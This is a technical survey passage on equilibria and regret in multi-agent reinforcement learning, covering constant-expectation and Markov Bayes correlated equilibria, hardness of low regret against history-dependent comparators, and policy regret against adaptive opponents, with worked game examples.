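An equilibrium found by backward induction may no longer be an equilibrium if players learn their later recommendations in advance. In one example, player 1 can stop and earn 5/4 or enter a game in which both players choose Bach or Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, player 1 earns 2 and player 2 earns 1. If both choose Stravinsky, the payoffs are reversed, and if they disagree, both earn nothing. Tossing a coin to decide whether both play Bach or both play Stravinsky is a correlated equilibrium of that game. It gives player 1 an expected payoff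 of 3/2, which is more than 5/4, so player 1 enters under backward induction.

A player who has read the whole policy knows which concert it will get. If the recommendation is Bach, player 1 enters and earns 2. If it is Stravinsky, entering earns only 1, so player 1 stops and earns 1.25. Stopping in that case raises its average from 1.5 to (2 + 1.25)/2 = 1.625, so the original recommendations are not a normal-form correlated equilibrium.

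To repair this, Anagnostides and colleagues define a constant-expectation correlated equilibrium, in which every recommendation a player can get at a state gives that player the same expected payoff. Every Nash equilibrium has this property, and so do some correlated ones. In the concert game, for example, the mediator can choose with equal probability between Bach for both, Stravinsky for both, and Bach for player 1 with Stravinsky for player 2. Each player then expects 1 whichever recommendation it gets, and would expect less by disobeying. Player 1 therefore prefers to stop, whatever its policy recommends for the concert game. If the mediator always recommends Bach to both, player 1 enters and earns 2.

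The mediator also draws the recommendations independently across states, so a player's recommendations for later states don't change the values of those states, and backward induction is valid again.

To find the constant payoffs, the algorithm tries every combination on a grid with spacing ε/H and solves a linear program for each. When total payoffs lie between 0 and 1, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the grid has 101 values per player, so there are up to 10,201 programs per state for two players and about 10.5 billion for five. Ignoring a factor that depends on the length of the numbers in the input, the running time is S(AH/ε)^O(n), which is polynomial only when the number of players n is fixed.

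If recommendations must be independent across states, this growth is probably unavoidable. Finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard for many players, even with two steps, two actions per player and an allowed error proportional to 1/n. It is also PPAD-hard for three players if the error must be exponentially small.

The argument for many players covers games in which each player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate games with its neighbours. Let d be the amount by which a player prefers action 1 to action 0, given what the others do. Anagnostides and colleagues change the payoffs to 1/2 + αd for action 0 and 1/2 + d/2 for action 1, with α between 0 and 1/2. A player obeys a recommendation of 1 only if the average of d given that recommendation is at least zero, and obeys a recommendation of 0 only if the average of d given that recommendation is at most zero. If the player's average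 payoff is the same after either recommendation, half the first average equals α times the second, so both averages are zero. A player who sometimes gets each recommendation is therefore indifferent between the actions, and the players' separate action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

Anagnostides and colleagues leave open whether correlating recommendations across states could avoid the hardness. Such correlation can form equilibria. In the concert example, the mediator can toss one coin and recommend either "enter, then Bach" or "stop, and Stravinsky if you enter". Player 1 obeys either recommendation and earns 1.625 on average.

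### Markov Bayes CCE

Learning players often keep changing their policies. *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (D'Andrea and Light, 2026) defines an equilibrium that describes what such players do over time in a discounted game. In this equilibrium, a whole policy profile is drawn once, but a player can deviate at only one step.

In a Markov Bayes CCE, a lottery picks a profile Π of stationary policies in which the players randomise independently. A state s then comes up as often as it would if everyone followed Π. The players see s but not Π, and a mediator who knows Π draws their actions from it. Before seeing its own action, a player may replace it with a fixed action b for this step only, and everyone follows Π from the next state on. Let Qᵢ(Π; s, a) be player i's expected total reward if the players choose the joint action a in state s and then follow Π. The equilibrium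 condition is

E[Qᵢ(Π; s, (b, a₋ᵢ))] ≤ E[Qᵢ(Π; s, a)]

for every player i, every action b and every state s that can come up. The averages are over Π given s, and over actions drawn from Π.

D'Andrea and Light illustrate the definition with two players who decide whether to invest in a shared resource. Each player earns 1 in the good state and nothing in the bad state. Investing costs the investor 1/2 in either state. From the bad state, the chance of moving to the good state is a third of the number of investors. From the good state, the chance of staying is 3/4 whatever the players do, so nobody invests in the good state. The discount factor is 0.8.

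Let x and y be the probabilities that player 1 and player 2 invest in the bad state. For player 1, being in the good state rather than the bad one is worth

D = (1 + x/2) / (0.4 + 4(x + y)/15).

One extra investment costs 1/2 and returns 0.8 × D/3, so it is worthwhile when D > 15/8. This simplifies to y < 1/2, so a player wants to invest exactly when the other invests less than half the time. The stationary Nash equilibria have investment probabilities (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2), and no other investment probabilities are possible in a stationary Markov CCE.

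A Markov Bayes CCE allows more. Suppose the lottery picks (2/3, 0) or (0, 2/3) with equal probability, so each player invests a third of the time on average. If player 1 invests once in the bad state instead of not investing, it gains 3/26 under the first profile and loses 1/26 under the second, for an average gain of 1/26. Following the lottery also gains 1/26 on average, because player 1 then invests two thirds of the time under the first profile and never under the second, so no one-step deviation does better than following it.

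Replacing the whole policy does. The table gives player 1's expected total reward from the bad state. In the last row, player 1 can see the other player's investments.

| Player 1 in the bad state | Other never invests | Other invests 2/3 of the time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the lottery | 0.385 | 1.538 | 0.962 |
| Always invests | 0.500 | 1.447 | 0.974 |
| Invests until the other does, then never again | 0.500 | 1.489 | **0.995** |

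A player can gain a little by deviating to a stationary policy, and more by deviating to one with memory, because the other player's first investment reveals which profile the lottery picked. In the repeated bridge game, the single draw is also a Markov Bayes CCE, even though a driver with memory could exploit it. The game has only one state, so the Markov Bayes CCE condition reduces to the one-shot CCE condition, which ignores what players learn from earlier rounds.

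In return for allowing only one-step deviations, D'Andrea and Light get an equilibrium that ordinary learning algorithms reach. A comparison with a whole alternative policy would have to specify how the other learners would have adapted to a different course of play. Their regret notion, adaptive Markov coarse regret, avoids this. At each visit to a state, it measures what a player would have gained by taking action b once and then letting everyone follow the policies of that moment:

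gainᵢ(Π; s, b) = E[Qᵢ(Π; s, (b, a₋ᵢ))] − Vᵢ(Π; s).

For each player and state, the regret is the total gain over all visits from the best fixed b in hindsight, or zero if that total is negative. The overall regret is the sum of these values over players and states, divided by the number of steps played. If it goes to zero, the record of visited states and current policies approaches the set of Markov Bayes CCEs under either of two standard patterns of play. Either the policies change ever more slowly along one infinite run, or each policy stays fixed for a whole episode.

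The regret is small if each player has low regret separately at every state and can accurately estimate the value of the current policies. D'Andrea and Light prove that two standard kinds of algorithm meet both conditions. A policy-gradient method shifts each player's policy after every episode towards actions that were followed by high rewards. Its regret shrinks as E^(−1/3) after E episodes, so halving the bound takes eight times as much play. An actor-critic method, which learns the values and the policies together in one endless run, has a weaker guarantee. In the investment game, the rate's exponent is just under 1/12, so halving the bound takes more than 4,000 times as much play.

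They also prove a converse by constructing, for every Markov Bayes CCE, learning algorithms with vanishing regret whose long-run behaviour is that equilibrium. No narrower concept could therefore describe all such learners.

When each player has little influence on the state, the loss from ignoring whole-policy deviations is small. Averaging the players' actions at each state then gives an approximate stationary Markov CCE, which resists whole-policy deviations, including those with memory. For example, suppose a resource switches between good and degraded condition depending on its average use by N players. If average use can shift the transition probabilities by at most 0.5, every transition has probability at least 0.1, γ = 0.9, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a deviator gains at most about 3.2/N per step in a discounted average. This is 0.032 for 100 players. For two players the bound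 is about 1.6, which is uninformative because the largest possible reward per step is 1.

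## Regret against Markov and history-dependent comparators

A player who has finished a series of episodes can look back and ask how much more a different policy would have earned. External regret measures this. Suppose that in episode t, for t from 1 to T, the players used the policies πᵗ. Player i's external regret is

Regᵢ(Φ) = max Σₜ [ Vᵢ(μ, π₋ᵢᵗ) − Vᵢ(πᵗ) ],

where the maximum runs over the policies μ in a set Φ, the comparator class. The comparator μ is the same in every episode, and the opponents' policies stay as they were played. A learner has "no regret" if its regret per episode goes to zero as T grows.

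The sum of the values Vᵢ(μ, π₋ᵢᵗ) over the T episodes is T times the value of μ against the uniform mixture of π₋ᵢ¹, …, π₋ᵢᵀ. The best policy in hindsight is therefore a best response to this mixture, and it generally needs memory even if the opponents played Markov policies in every episode.

In the 12-step matching game, each match earns a reward of 1/12. Suppose the opponent always plays 1 in 500 episodes and always plays 2 in another 500, in random order. The best Markov policy in hindsight earns 500 in total, while a policy that guesses at the first step of each episode and then copies the opponent earns about 958. A learner that earned 500 therefore has zero regret against Markov comparators but a regret of about 458 against history-dependent ones.

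Regret can also be negative, because the learner can change its policy between episodes while the comparator is fixed. If the opponent had strictly alternated between its two policies, a learner that noticed the pattern could have earned close to 1,000, more than any fixed policy.

### Low regret and coarse correlated equilibrium

Let P be the joint policy that draws one of the T episodes at random and replays the policies used in it. Dividing the regret by T gives

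Regᵢ(Φ)/T = max Vᵢ(μ, P₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(P),

which is the most player i can gain by committing to a policy in Φ while the others follow P. If Φ contains all history-dependent policies, P is an ε-CCE exactly when every player's regret is at most εT. Foster and colleagues call this the equivalence of no regret and CCE. If Φ contains only Markov policies, low regret gives a weaker equilibrium that rules out only Markov deviations.

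Suppose the two drivers at the narrow bridge train for three episodes of 12 days. Both always wait in the first episode, only driver 1 goes in the second, and only driver 2 goes in the third. Each driver earns 120 in total, and no Markov policy would have earned more against the other's three policies, so both have zero regret against Markov comparators. A driver who went on the first day of each episode and then responded to what the other did would have earned 131. If the drivers repeat this cycle forever, each driver's regret against comparators with memory grows by 11 every three episodes.

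When a one-shot game is repeated T times, simple algorithms keep regret below a constant times √T whatever the opponents do. One of them, Hedge, gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with the total reward the action would have earned. Players who all use such algorithms approach a CCE without coordinating. A Markov game can be treated as a one-shot game whose actions are policies, so the same algorithms apply in principle, but the number of policies is enormous.

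### Learning against an arbitrary opponent

Liu and colleagues asked when a learner can have low regret against an opponent who may choose any policy in each episode. The answer depends on whether the learner sees the opponent's policy after each episode or sees only its actions. In the table, A is the number of joint actions, N is the number of different policies the opponent uses, and the bounds leave out constants and logarithms.

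| Learner sees | Comparators | Opponent's policies | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Markov | One fixed policy with memory | At least min(T, 2ᴴ) |
| Actions | Markov | Random draws from H Markov policies | At least min(T, 2ᴴ)/H |
| Actions and policy | Markov | Any | At most √(H⁴S²AT) |
| Actions and policy | All | N policies, with or without memory | At most √(H⁴S²AT) + √(NSAH³T) + √(N²H²T) |
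| Actions and policy | All | Any deterministic Markov policies | At least min(T, 2ᴴ) |

The first lower bound uses a game in which the learner must guess a secret list of actions. In a one-state version with 12 steps, the learner has four actions at each step, and the opponent's list specifies one for each of the first eleven steps. The opponent plays the same action throughout, unless the learner follows the list exactly, in which case it gives the learner a reward of 1 in the last step. The best comparator is the Markov policy that follows the list, which earns 1 per episode. The learner finds out only whether its latest attempt was right, and there are about 4.2 million possible lists, so after 1,000 episodes it has almost certainly earned nothing.

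The difficulty in this example comes from the opponent's memory, since the comparator has none. An opponent without memory can create the same difficulty by drawing from H Markov policies, because it can simulate a latent MDP this way. Kwon and colleagues had already shown that learning a good Markov policy in a latent MDP can take about 4ᴴ episodes.

If the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, the learner can read the list directly. It can also estimate what every comparator would have earned in that episode. Liu and colleagues' algorithm for a finite comparator class, OP-EXP3, therefore works like Hedge, with whole policies as the actions:

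1. The learner draws a policy from the comparator class according to the current weights and plays it.
2. It sees the opponent's policy and estimates the value of every comparator against it, adding a bonus for states and actions it has rarely tried.
3. It increases the weight of each comparator exponentially with its total estimated value so far.

The algorithm's regret is at most about H√(T·ln|Φ|), where |Φ| is the number of comparators, plus a term for learning the transitions. In the twelve-week shop game, an owner has 2²⁴ deterministic Markov policies, so ln|Φ| is about 17. If the owner sees the rival's prices, a deterministic history-dependent policy must choose an action in about 11 million situations, even after redundant ones are removed, so ln|Φ| is about 7.8 million. The owner needs about 2,400 episodes with Markov comparators, and 1.1 billion with history-dependent ones, before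 the first term averages one week's maximum reward per episode.

The second algorithm avoids this problem if the opponent uses only a few policies. The best comparator is a best response to some mixture of those policies, so the learner needs only one response per mixture. With three opponent policies and weights in steps of 0.001, there are 501,501 mixtures, a number whose logarithm is about 13. The learner rebuilds its list of responses and resets its weights whenever the opponent reveals a new policy or the learner has collected enough new data about the transitions. Its regret per episode still goes to zero if the opponent keeps adding policies, as long as their number grows more slowly than √T.

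Neither algorithm is computationally efficient, and Liu and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable even if the learner knows the game and the opponent's few Markov policies. They use the game built from a 3-SAT formula, in which the opponent draws one of M clauses at the start of each episode. If the formula has a solution, the best Markov comparator earns T, so a learner with low regret earns nearly T. If it has no solution, every Markov policy fails at least one clause and earns at most 1 − 1/M per episode on average. An efficient learner with low regret would therefore solve 3-SAT, since one could run it and check whether its total reward was closer to T or to (1 − 1/M)T.

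This proof needs a correction. In the game as written, the opponent's first action reveals the clause, so a learner with memory can earn total reward T even when the formula is unsatisfiable. The proof works if the learner must play Markov policies. It also works for all learners if the reduction first passes the 3-SAT instance through the paper's latent MDP construction, which lets the learner see only whether it has won.

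### Fitting random actions in hindsight

The last row of the table has a simple proof. The game has one state and two actions for each player, and the learner gets a reward of 1 if the two actions match in the last step and 0 otherwise. Before each episode, the opponent draws one of its 2ᴴ deterministic Markov policies by tossing a coin for each step.

Let H = 20 and T = 1,000. However the learner plays, it matches the last action half the time, so its expected reward is 500. In hindsight, a comparator with memory can use the opponent's first 19 actions as a label for the episode. There are 524,288 possible labels, so among 1,000 episodes the expected number of pairs that share one is 0.95. In about 39% of runs, no two episodes share a label, and the comparator can get a reward of 1,000 by playing the last action that followed each label. Averaged over all runs, pairs of episodes that share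 a label but end differently reduce the comparator's reward by about 0.5, to about 999.5, so the learner's expected regret is about 499.5.

In a new episode, the opponent's last action is still a fair coin toss, independent of the first 19, so the comparator earns 1/2 in expectation, as any policy would. The chance that its list even contains the new episode's label is about 0.2%. The comparator has overfit the past episodes, like a statistical model with more parameters than data points that fits its data perfectly but can't predict new data.

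Markov comparators overfit much less. The best one picks whichever last action came up more often in the 1,000 episodes and earns about 513 on average. The history-dependent comparator's advantage shrinks only when the labels start to repeat. After 52 million episodes, each label has come up about 100 times, and the best list is right about 54% of the time.

In the matching game, by contrast, the comparator's memory also helps in new episodes, because the opponent's first action predicts the rest. High regret against history-dependent comparators is therefore not enough to tell whether the learner missed a pattern or there was no pattern and the comparator class was too large for the number of episodes.

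### When every player is a learner

The opponents in Liu and colleagues' lower bounds are free to hide combinations. Players who all run the same learning algorithm might do better, and low regret in this case would be enough to reach a CCE. Foster and colleagues prove that this is also hard if the comparators may use memory. They have three results:

- With two players who use Markov policies in every episode, no polynomial-time algorithm gives both players low regret, unless there is also one for finding Nash equilibria of one-shot games.
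- With three players who may use any efficiently computable policies, the same is true, under a slightly stronger assumption that also rules out randomised algorithms for Nash equilibria.
- With n players and an unknown game, an algorithm needs a number of queries to the game that grows exponentially in n, however much computing time it has.

The results also apply to a central algorithm that chooses everyone's policies, as long as the players randomise independently in each episode. The first two results apply even if the algorithm knows the full game. The results don't apply if the number of episodes is exponentially large.

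The proof of the first result starts from a one-shot game whose Nash equilibrium we want to find. The players repeat this game H times, with all payoffs divided by H. Suppose an algorithm produces T pairs of Markov policies with low regret for both players. Playing one of these pairs, chosen at random, is then an approximate CCE. The proof shows that in at least one of the T pairs, the policies at some step and state form an approximate Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game.

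Suppose none of them does. Then at every step, one of the players could gain by responding to the other's current action probabilities if it knew which pair was being replayed. A deviator with memory can learn nearly enough about which pair it is by starting with a weight of 1/T on each pair and updating the weights by Bayes' rule, as a player does against a mixture of types. In online learning, this is known as Vovk's aggregating algorithm.

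The deviator may never identify the pair, since several pairs may prescribe almost the same behaviour, but it only has to predict the opponent's next action. Its predictions give any sequence of the opponent's actions at least 1/T times the probability that the true policy gives it. The predicted log-probability therefore falls below the true one by at most ln T over the whole episode, so the average error per step shrinks as H grows. With T = 1,000 and H = 1,000, the predicted action probabilities are on average within about 0.06 of the true ones in total variation.

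A deviator who responds to these predictions earns nearly as much as one who knew the pair. If no pair were close to a Nash equilibrium at any step, one of the players could gain enough by deviating that the average would not be an approximate CCE. An efficient low-regret algorithm could therefore be used to find a Nash equilibrium efficiently, by checking every step and state of all T pairs.

The argument also shows why the result doesn't cover a number of episodes T that is exponential in H. The players are correlated only through the hidden draw of an episode, and when there are few episodes, a deviator can soon learn enough about that draw. If ln T is as large as H, the deviator may not have time to do so.

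### The adviser

If players can use memory within an episode, the proof fails because the others can punish a deviator. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of punishment can sustain behaviour that is far from any equilibrium of the one-shot game.

Foster and colleagues block this by adding a third player, an adviser, following a construction by Borgs and colleagues for repeated games. At each step, the adviser names one of the other two players and an action for that player. The adviser earns what the named player would have gained in the one-shot game by switching to that action, and the named player loses the same amount. The first two players receive no other payoffs.

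Suppose the one-shot game is the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. If both players cooperate, the adviser can name player 1 and "defect", which earns it 5 − 3 = 2 at player 1's expense. If both defect, no advice earns a positive payoff, because neither player could gain by switching. Whatever the other two do, some advice earns at least zero on average, so they can't punish the adviser by pushing its payoff below zero. The adviser predicts their actions as the deviator did. If their play is often far from a Nash equilibrium, the adviser can earn a positive payoff, and either player could avoid the losses by responding well to the other. In an approximate CCE, the first two players therefore play close to a Nash equilibrium a good part of the time.

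This construction needs a third player, and Foster and colleagues left open whether the same difficulty arises for two players with memory. It might not, since Littman and Stone found a polynomial-time algorithm for computing Nash equilibria of infinitely repeated two-player games, and Foster and colleagues note that it extends to finite horizons. A repeated one-shot game therefore can't be the hard case for two players.

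Two hardness results from 2026 leave the two-player question open. Farina and colleagues cover two players, but they study a single stationary joint policy, which can correlate the players' actions directly. Yorulmaz and colleagues study mixtures of a few product policies, as Foster and colleagues do, and extend the hardness to discounted games. They show that, for every fixed discount factor, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a CCE of this form to within an error that shrinks polynomially with the size of the game. The result assumes the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, which says that finding Nash equilibria takes nearly exponential time. They state the theorem for general-sum games and don't present it as an answer to the two-player question.

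### What learners can still achieve

These hardness results depend on three conditions: the comparators have memory, the players randomise independently, and the running time must be polynomial. Relaxing any one of them makes low regret possible.

*Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* (Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2022) gives an efficient algorithm for players who learn independently, with regret measured against Markov policies. Each player faces an ordinary Markov decision process in every episode, but this process changes as the others change their policies. The algorithm keeps these changes small by making every player's policies move slowly. Over T episodes, total regret grows as T^(3/4) if each player learns the exact value of each of its actions after every episode, and as T^(8/9) if it sees only its own losses and every state is reachable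 often enough. Halving the regret per episode takes 16 times as many episodes in the first case and 512 times as many in the second.

The bounds hold for swap regret, which is at least as large as external regret. Swap regret compares the player's result with what it would have got by replacing each action, wherever it occurs in a given state, with a fixed alternative. Low swap regret leads to a correlated equilibrium, but only with respect to Markov deviations. The drivers' three-episode cycle has no swap regret, because the bridge signal is a correlated equilibrium of the one-day game, but a driver with memory can still exploit the cycle.

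Yorulmaz and colleagues, citing a 2025 version of the paper, say its sublinear regret bound applies only to games where players affect one another's losses but not the transitions. In the 2022 version, the T^(3/4) bound is claimed for general Markov games, and the bound for that special case is much smaller, of order log T.

Shared randomness also removes the obstacle. The players can run V-learning for the first T^(2/3) episodes, then use common random numbers to replay its output for the rest. With T = 1,000,000, they train for 10,000 episodes, which leaves an error of about 1% per episode, ignoring game-dependent factors. Their total regret is then about 2% of the maximum, even against comparators with memory. Foster and colleagues argue that shared randomness makes the question of low regret uninteresting, because any method for finding a CCE then also gives low regret.

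V-learning can still have high regret while it trains, because its players then use independent Markov policies and the first hardness result applies. Its output avoids that result because it mixes a huge number of product policies. For two shops that trained for 100 three-week episodes with two states, Foster and colleagues' count allows up to 100⁶⁰¹ of them, and a deviator can't work out which one it faces. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (Yorulmaz and Basar, 2025) reduces the error of such a shared-seed equilibrium to the order of log T/T, also against deviations with memory. Its players are told the expected reward and transitions for each of their own actions, which V-learning's players have to estimate.

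Finally, the players can accept a longer running time. Yorulmaz and colleagues give an algorithm for independent learners that works against history-dependent comparators and reaches an error of order T^(−3/(3H+1)) after T episodes. Ignoring other factors, an error of 0.1 takes about 2,200 episodes when H = 3 and about 2 trillion when H = 12. In a discounted game, the players can ignore all but the early steps, which makes the number of episodes quasipolynomial. Their hardness result doesn't rule this out.

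### Which comparator to use

If the learner can't see the opponent's actions, achieving low external regret can take a number of episodes exponential in H, even when the opponent uses Markov policies. Researchers have therefore turned to weaker benchmarks. In a zero-sum game, one such benchmark is the value of the game, which is the reward the learner could have guaranteed against any opponent.

The empirical Nash value is a stronger benchmark. It is the reward the learner could have guaranteed if it had known that the opponent would use, at each step and state, only action probabilities it actually used there in some episode. If the opponent never changes its policy, this equals the reward of a best response. In *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove that regret against this benchmark can be as low as about H^(3/2)·S·√(AT),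 where A counts only the learner's actions. Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

Earlier methods achieved only T^(2/3) regret in the worst case, because their estimates of later states lag behind changes in the opponent's play. Suppose a second-step state gives the learner a loss of 0 for 990,000 episodes and then a loss of 1 in each of the next 10,000. The average loss the learner has seen there never rises above 0.01, so over those last 10,000 episodes its first-step choices account for a total loss of at most 100, when the real loss is 10,000. Giving more weight to recent episodes reduces the lag but makes the estimates noisier.

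The table compares five benchmarks over 1,000 episodes. The first two opponents play the 12-step matching game, and the third tosses coins in the 20-step game where only the last step gives a reward.

| Benchmark | Always 1 | Always 1 in 900 episodes, always 2 in 100 | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the game | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Empirical Nash value | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Best Markov policy | 1,000 | 900 | 513 |
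| Best policy using the step and the opponent's last action | 1,000 | 992 | 518 |
| Best history-dependent policy | 1,000 | 992 | 999.5 |

The empirical Nash value doesn't depend on how often the opponent used each policy, so the 100 unusual episodes lower it to 500. The best Markov policy does depend on those frequencies, but it can't react within an episode.

Foster and colleagues doubt that there is a definitive answer about which comparator class is right. They argue for memory by noting that applied work in multi-agent learning commonly uses policies with memory, and that memory helps even in their two-step matching game. If players can use memory, an outcome that resists only Markov deviations isn't stable. So despite their drawbacks, history-dependent comparators are the right ones for a player who wants an equilibrium that nobody will leave.

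A learner that wants to know whether it has exploited its opponents well has less reason to use comparators with full memory. In the coin-toss game, its large regret reflects only the comparator's ability to memorise. Comparators with a short memory are a reasonable compromise. In the table, remembering a single action gives the whole benefit of memory against the second opponent and adds only five points of overfitting against the third. Liu and colleagues' first algorithm allows any finite comparator class. In the shop game, one week of memory raises the number of episodes needed for the first term of its bound from about 2,400 to about 18,000, far below the 1.1 billion for full memory. The learner would still miss patterns that take longer than a week to appear, and storing a weight for each of the 2¹⁷⁸ one-week policies is infeasible, so the shorter memory saves data but not computation.

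All these comparisons also assume that the learner knows how its opponents would have played against the comparator. When each episode starts afresh and policies stay fixed during it, regret is calculated using the opponents' recorded policies. This doesn't work when players learn continuously along a single run, because the opponents would have adapted to different play. D'Andrea and Light write that it remains open whether independent learners in this setting can have low regret even against Markov comparators.

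## Regret when the opponent reacts to the learner

External regret is calculated as if the opponent would have made the same moves whatever the learner did. Suppose a learner defects in all 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, against tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat cooperates once and then defects 99 times, so the learner earns 5 + 99 = 104. Always cooperating would have earned only 3 against those same moves, so the learner has no external regret. But tit-for-tat would have answered cooperation with cooperation, so always cooperating would have earned 300.

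External regret can also be high when the learner has played well. A learner who cooperates throughout earns 300. Always defecting against the opponent's 100 recorded cooperative moves would have earned 500, so the learner's external regret is 200. But the opponent would have reacted to the defections, and always defecting would really have earned only 104.

### Policy regret

Policy regret compares the learner with a policy it could have followed from the start, and counts how the opponent would have reacted. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, credit Merhav and colleagues (2002) with first studying the problem, and Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) with the definition. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, extend it to Markov games. They describe the opponent by response functions fₜ, which turn the learner's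 policies in episodes 1 to t into the opponent's policy in episode t. The two regrets are then

R(T) = max Σₜ [ V(μ, fₜ(π¹, …, πᵗ)) − V(πᵗ, fₜ(π¹, …, πᵗ)) ],

PR(T) = max Σₜ [ V(μ, fₜ(μ, …, μ)) − V(πᵗ, fₜ(π¹, …, πᵗ)) ],

where both maxima run over the comparators μ. The subtracted term, what the learner earned, is the same in both. In R(T), the comparator meets the opponent's answer to the learner's own policies. In PR(T), it meets the answer to μ itself, played in every episode so far. If the opponent ignores the learner, the two are equal. In the example, the defecting learner has a policy regret of 300 − 104 = 196.

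Low regret of one kind doesn't imply low regret of the other. Arora and colleagues prove this with a learner who chooses 0 or 1 in each round. If its last two choices were both 1, it earns 1/2 for choosing 1 again and 1 for choosing 0. Otherwise it earns nothing. Always choosing 1 earns 1/2 per round, the most possible in the long run, but its external regret also grows by 1/2 per round, because a 0 would have earned more each time. To avoid external regret, the learner must almost never choose 1 three times in a row, so it can earn at most 1/3 per round. Its policy regret then grows by at least 1/6 per round. (Arora and colleagues say that such a learner earns almost nothing, but repeating 1, 1, 0 earns 1/3. The paper's main text also gives a symmetric version of the game, which doesn't work, because repeating 1, 1, 0, 0 there has neither kind of regret.)

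### Memory within and across episodes

An opponent can remember the earlier steps of an episode, the learner's policies in earlier episodes, or both. Suppose the 100 rounds against tit-for-tat form one episode, and tit-for-tat starts afresh in the next. Its policy then uses memory within each episode but stays the same across episodes. External regret correctly measures the learner's loss in this case, because V(μ, π₋ᵢ) includes the opponent's reactions to μ within the episode. The best comparator cooperates 99 times and then defects, for a total of 302, so a learner who always defects has an external regret of 198 per episode. If each round is its own episode, tit-for-tat's memory runs across episodes, and only policy regret captures the loss.

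Nguyen-Tang and Arora let both players use only Markov policies within an episode, so memory in their results operates only across episodes. An opponent has memory m if its response depends only on the learner's last m policies, including the current one. An opponent with m = 0 ignores the learner, and one with m = 1 responds only to the current policy. The opponent sees the learner's whole policy before the episode begins, not just the actions it leads to.

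### What can go wrong

In the table, the learner has A actions and the opponent has B, and the learner chooses among all deterministic Markov policies. The bounds omit constants and logarithms.

| Opponent | Policy regret after T episodes |
|---|---|
| Remembers all the learner's policies | At least proportional to T |
| Ignores the learner but switches among L policies | At least √(T(SA/L)ᴸ) |
| Answers the current policy by a fixed rule | At least min(T, Aᴴˢ) |
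| The same, with a consistent rule | At most H³S²AB + √(H⁵SA²BT) |
| Answers the last m policies by a fixed, consistent rule | At most proportional to √T, but large if some situations are rare |

In the first row, the opponent bases all its later play on the learner's policy in episode one. If the learner began with the policy it was most likely to choose, the opponent plays in a way that hurts it from then on, and otherwise in a way that helps it. A learner who begins with the wrong policy can't undo the mistake, so its policy regret grows in every later episode. Its external regret can still be zero, because no policy earns more against an opponent who is already punishing it. As written, the proof guarantees this loss only with the probability that the learner begins with its most likely policy, which may be tiny if the learner randomises. The opponent can instead reward the learner only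 for beginning with the policy it was least likely to choose, which makes the loss almost certain when there are many policies.

The opponent in the second row doesn't react at all, so the two regrets are equal. Nguyen-Tang and Arora use Liu and colleagues' simulation of a latent MDP, in which the opponent's changes of policy hide the dynamics. With S = A = L = 10, the learner needs about 10¹² episodes to reduce its regret to 0.1 per episode. Limiting the opponent's memory is not enough, so Nguyen-Tang and Arora also require the opponent to use the same response rule in every episode.

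Learning can be slow even when the opponent reacts by a fixed rule. In the third construction, the opponent's response to one policy earns the learner 1, and its response to every other policy earns the learner nothing. The game passes through the same states whatever the players do. Since the response to one policy gives no information about the response to another, the learner has to try them one by one. In the twelve-week shop game, that means trying up to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, pricing plans. On a fixed path of states, these plans produce only 4,096 different price sequences, but the rival can also react to prices planned for states that never occur.

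In Liu and colleagues' setting, seeing the opponent's policy after each episode made low external regret possible. It doesn't help here, because the learner needs to know how the opponent would have responded to a policy the learner didn't use.

### Consistent opponents

Nguyen-Tang and Arora call an opponent consistent if, whenever two of the learner's policies prescribe the same behaviour at some step and state, the opponent's responses to them also agree at that step and state. When m > 1, this condition applies to sequences of m policies.

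For m = 1, the opponent's behaviour at each step and state then depends only on the learner's action there, so the shop owner has to learn 12 × 2 × 2 = 48 responses instead of 16.8 million. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's algorithm estimates these responses and the transitions, then plays the policy that would earn the most under the most favourable estimates that still fit the data.

The rival's response depends only on the step, the state and the owner's price, so a simpler method is to average over it, as we did for a known Markov opponent. The owner then faces an ordinary MDP with unknown dynamics, for which standard algorithms have a regret of about √(H³SAT). Nguyen-Tang and Arora's bound is larger by a factor of H√(AB), which they attribute mainly to the need to learn the opponent's moves, but with averaging the learner doesn't have to learn them separately. In the shop game, ignoring constants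 and logarithms, the average regret per episode falls to a tenth of the maximum reward after about 4,800 episodes with this method, compared with 2.8 million under their bound.

An opponent with a longer memory keeps reacting to the old policy for up to m − 1 episodes after the learner changes policy. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's second algorithm therefore changes policy rarely, discards the first m − 1 episodes after each change, and gradually eliminates poor policies. Its regret bound grows as √(T/d\*), where d\* is the smallest positive probability with which any policy reaches any state and action at some step. If d\* is 1 in 10,000, this factor alone makes the bound 100 times larger. Nguyen-Tang and Arora suspect that some dependence on d\* is necessary but can't prove it. The reduction to an MDP suggests that it isn't, since some MDP algorithms achieve regret of order √T while rarely changing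 policy, and the learner can use one of them and discard the same episodes.

These rates also depend on the opponent's rule staying fixed. According to Arora and colleagues, if the opponent's rule may change over time and the learner sees only its own rewards, policy regret must grow as T^(2/3) in the worst case, even in problems without states.

### Leaders and followers

An opponent with m = 1 is like a follower who responds to the leader's announced plan. If the follower always best responds, the comparator's reward V(μ, f(μ)) is the leader's reward for committing to μ, and the highest such reward is called the Stackelberg value. Nguyen-Tang and Arora point out that learning this value is a special case of minimising policy regret. They also argue that consistency is natural, because an opponent who plays optimally against a known policy would be consistent.

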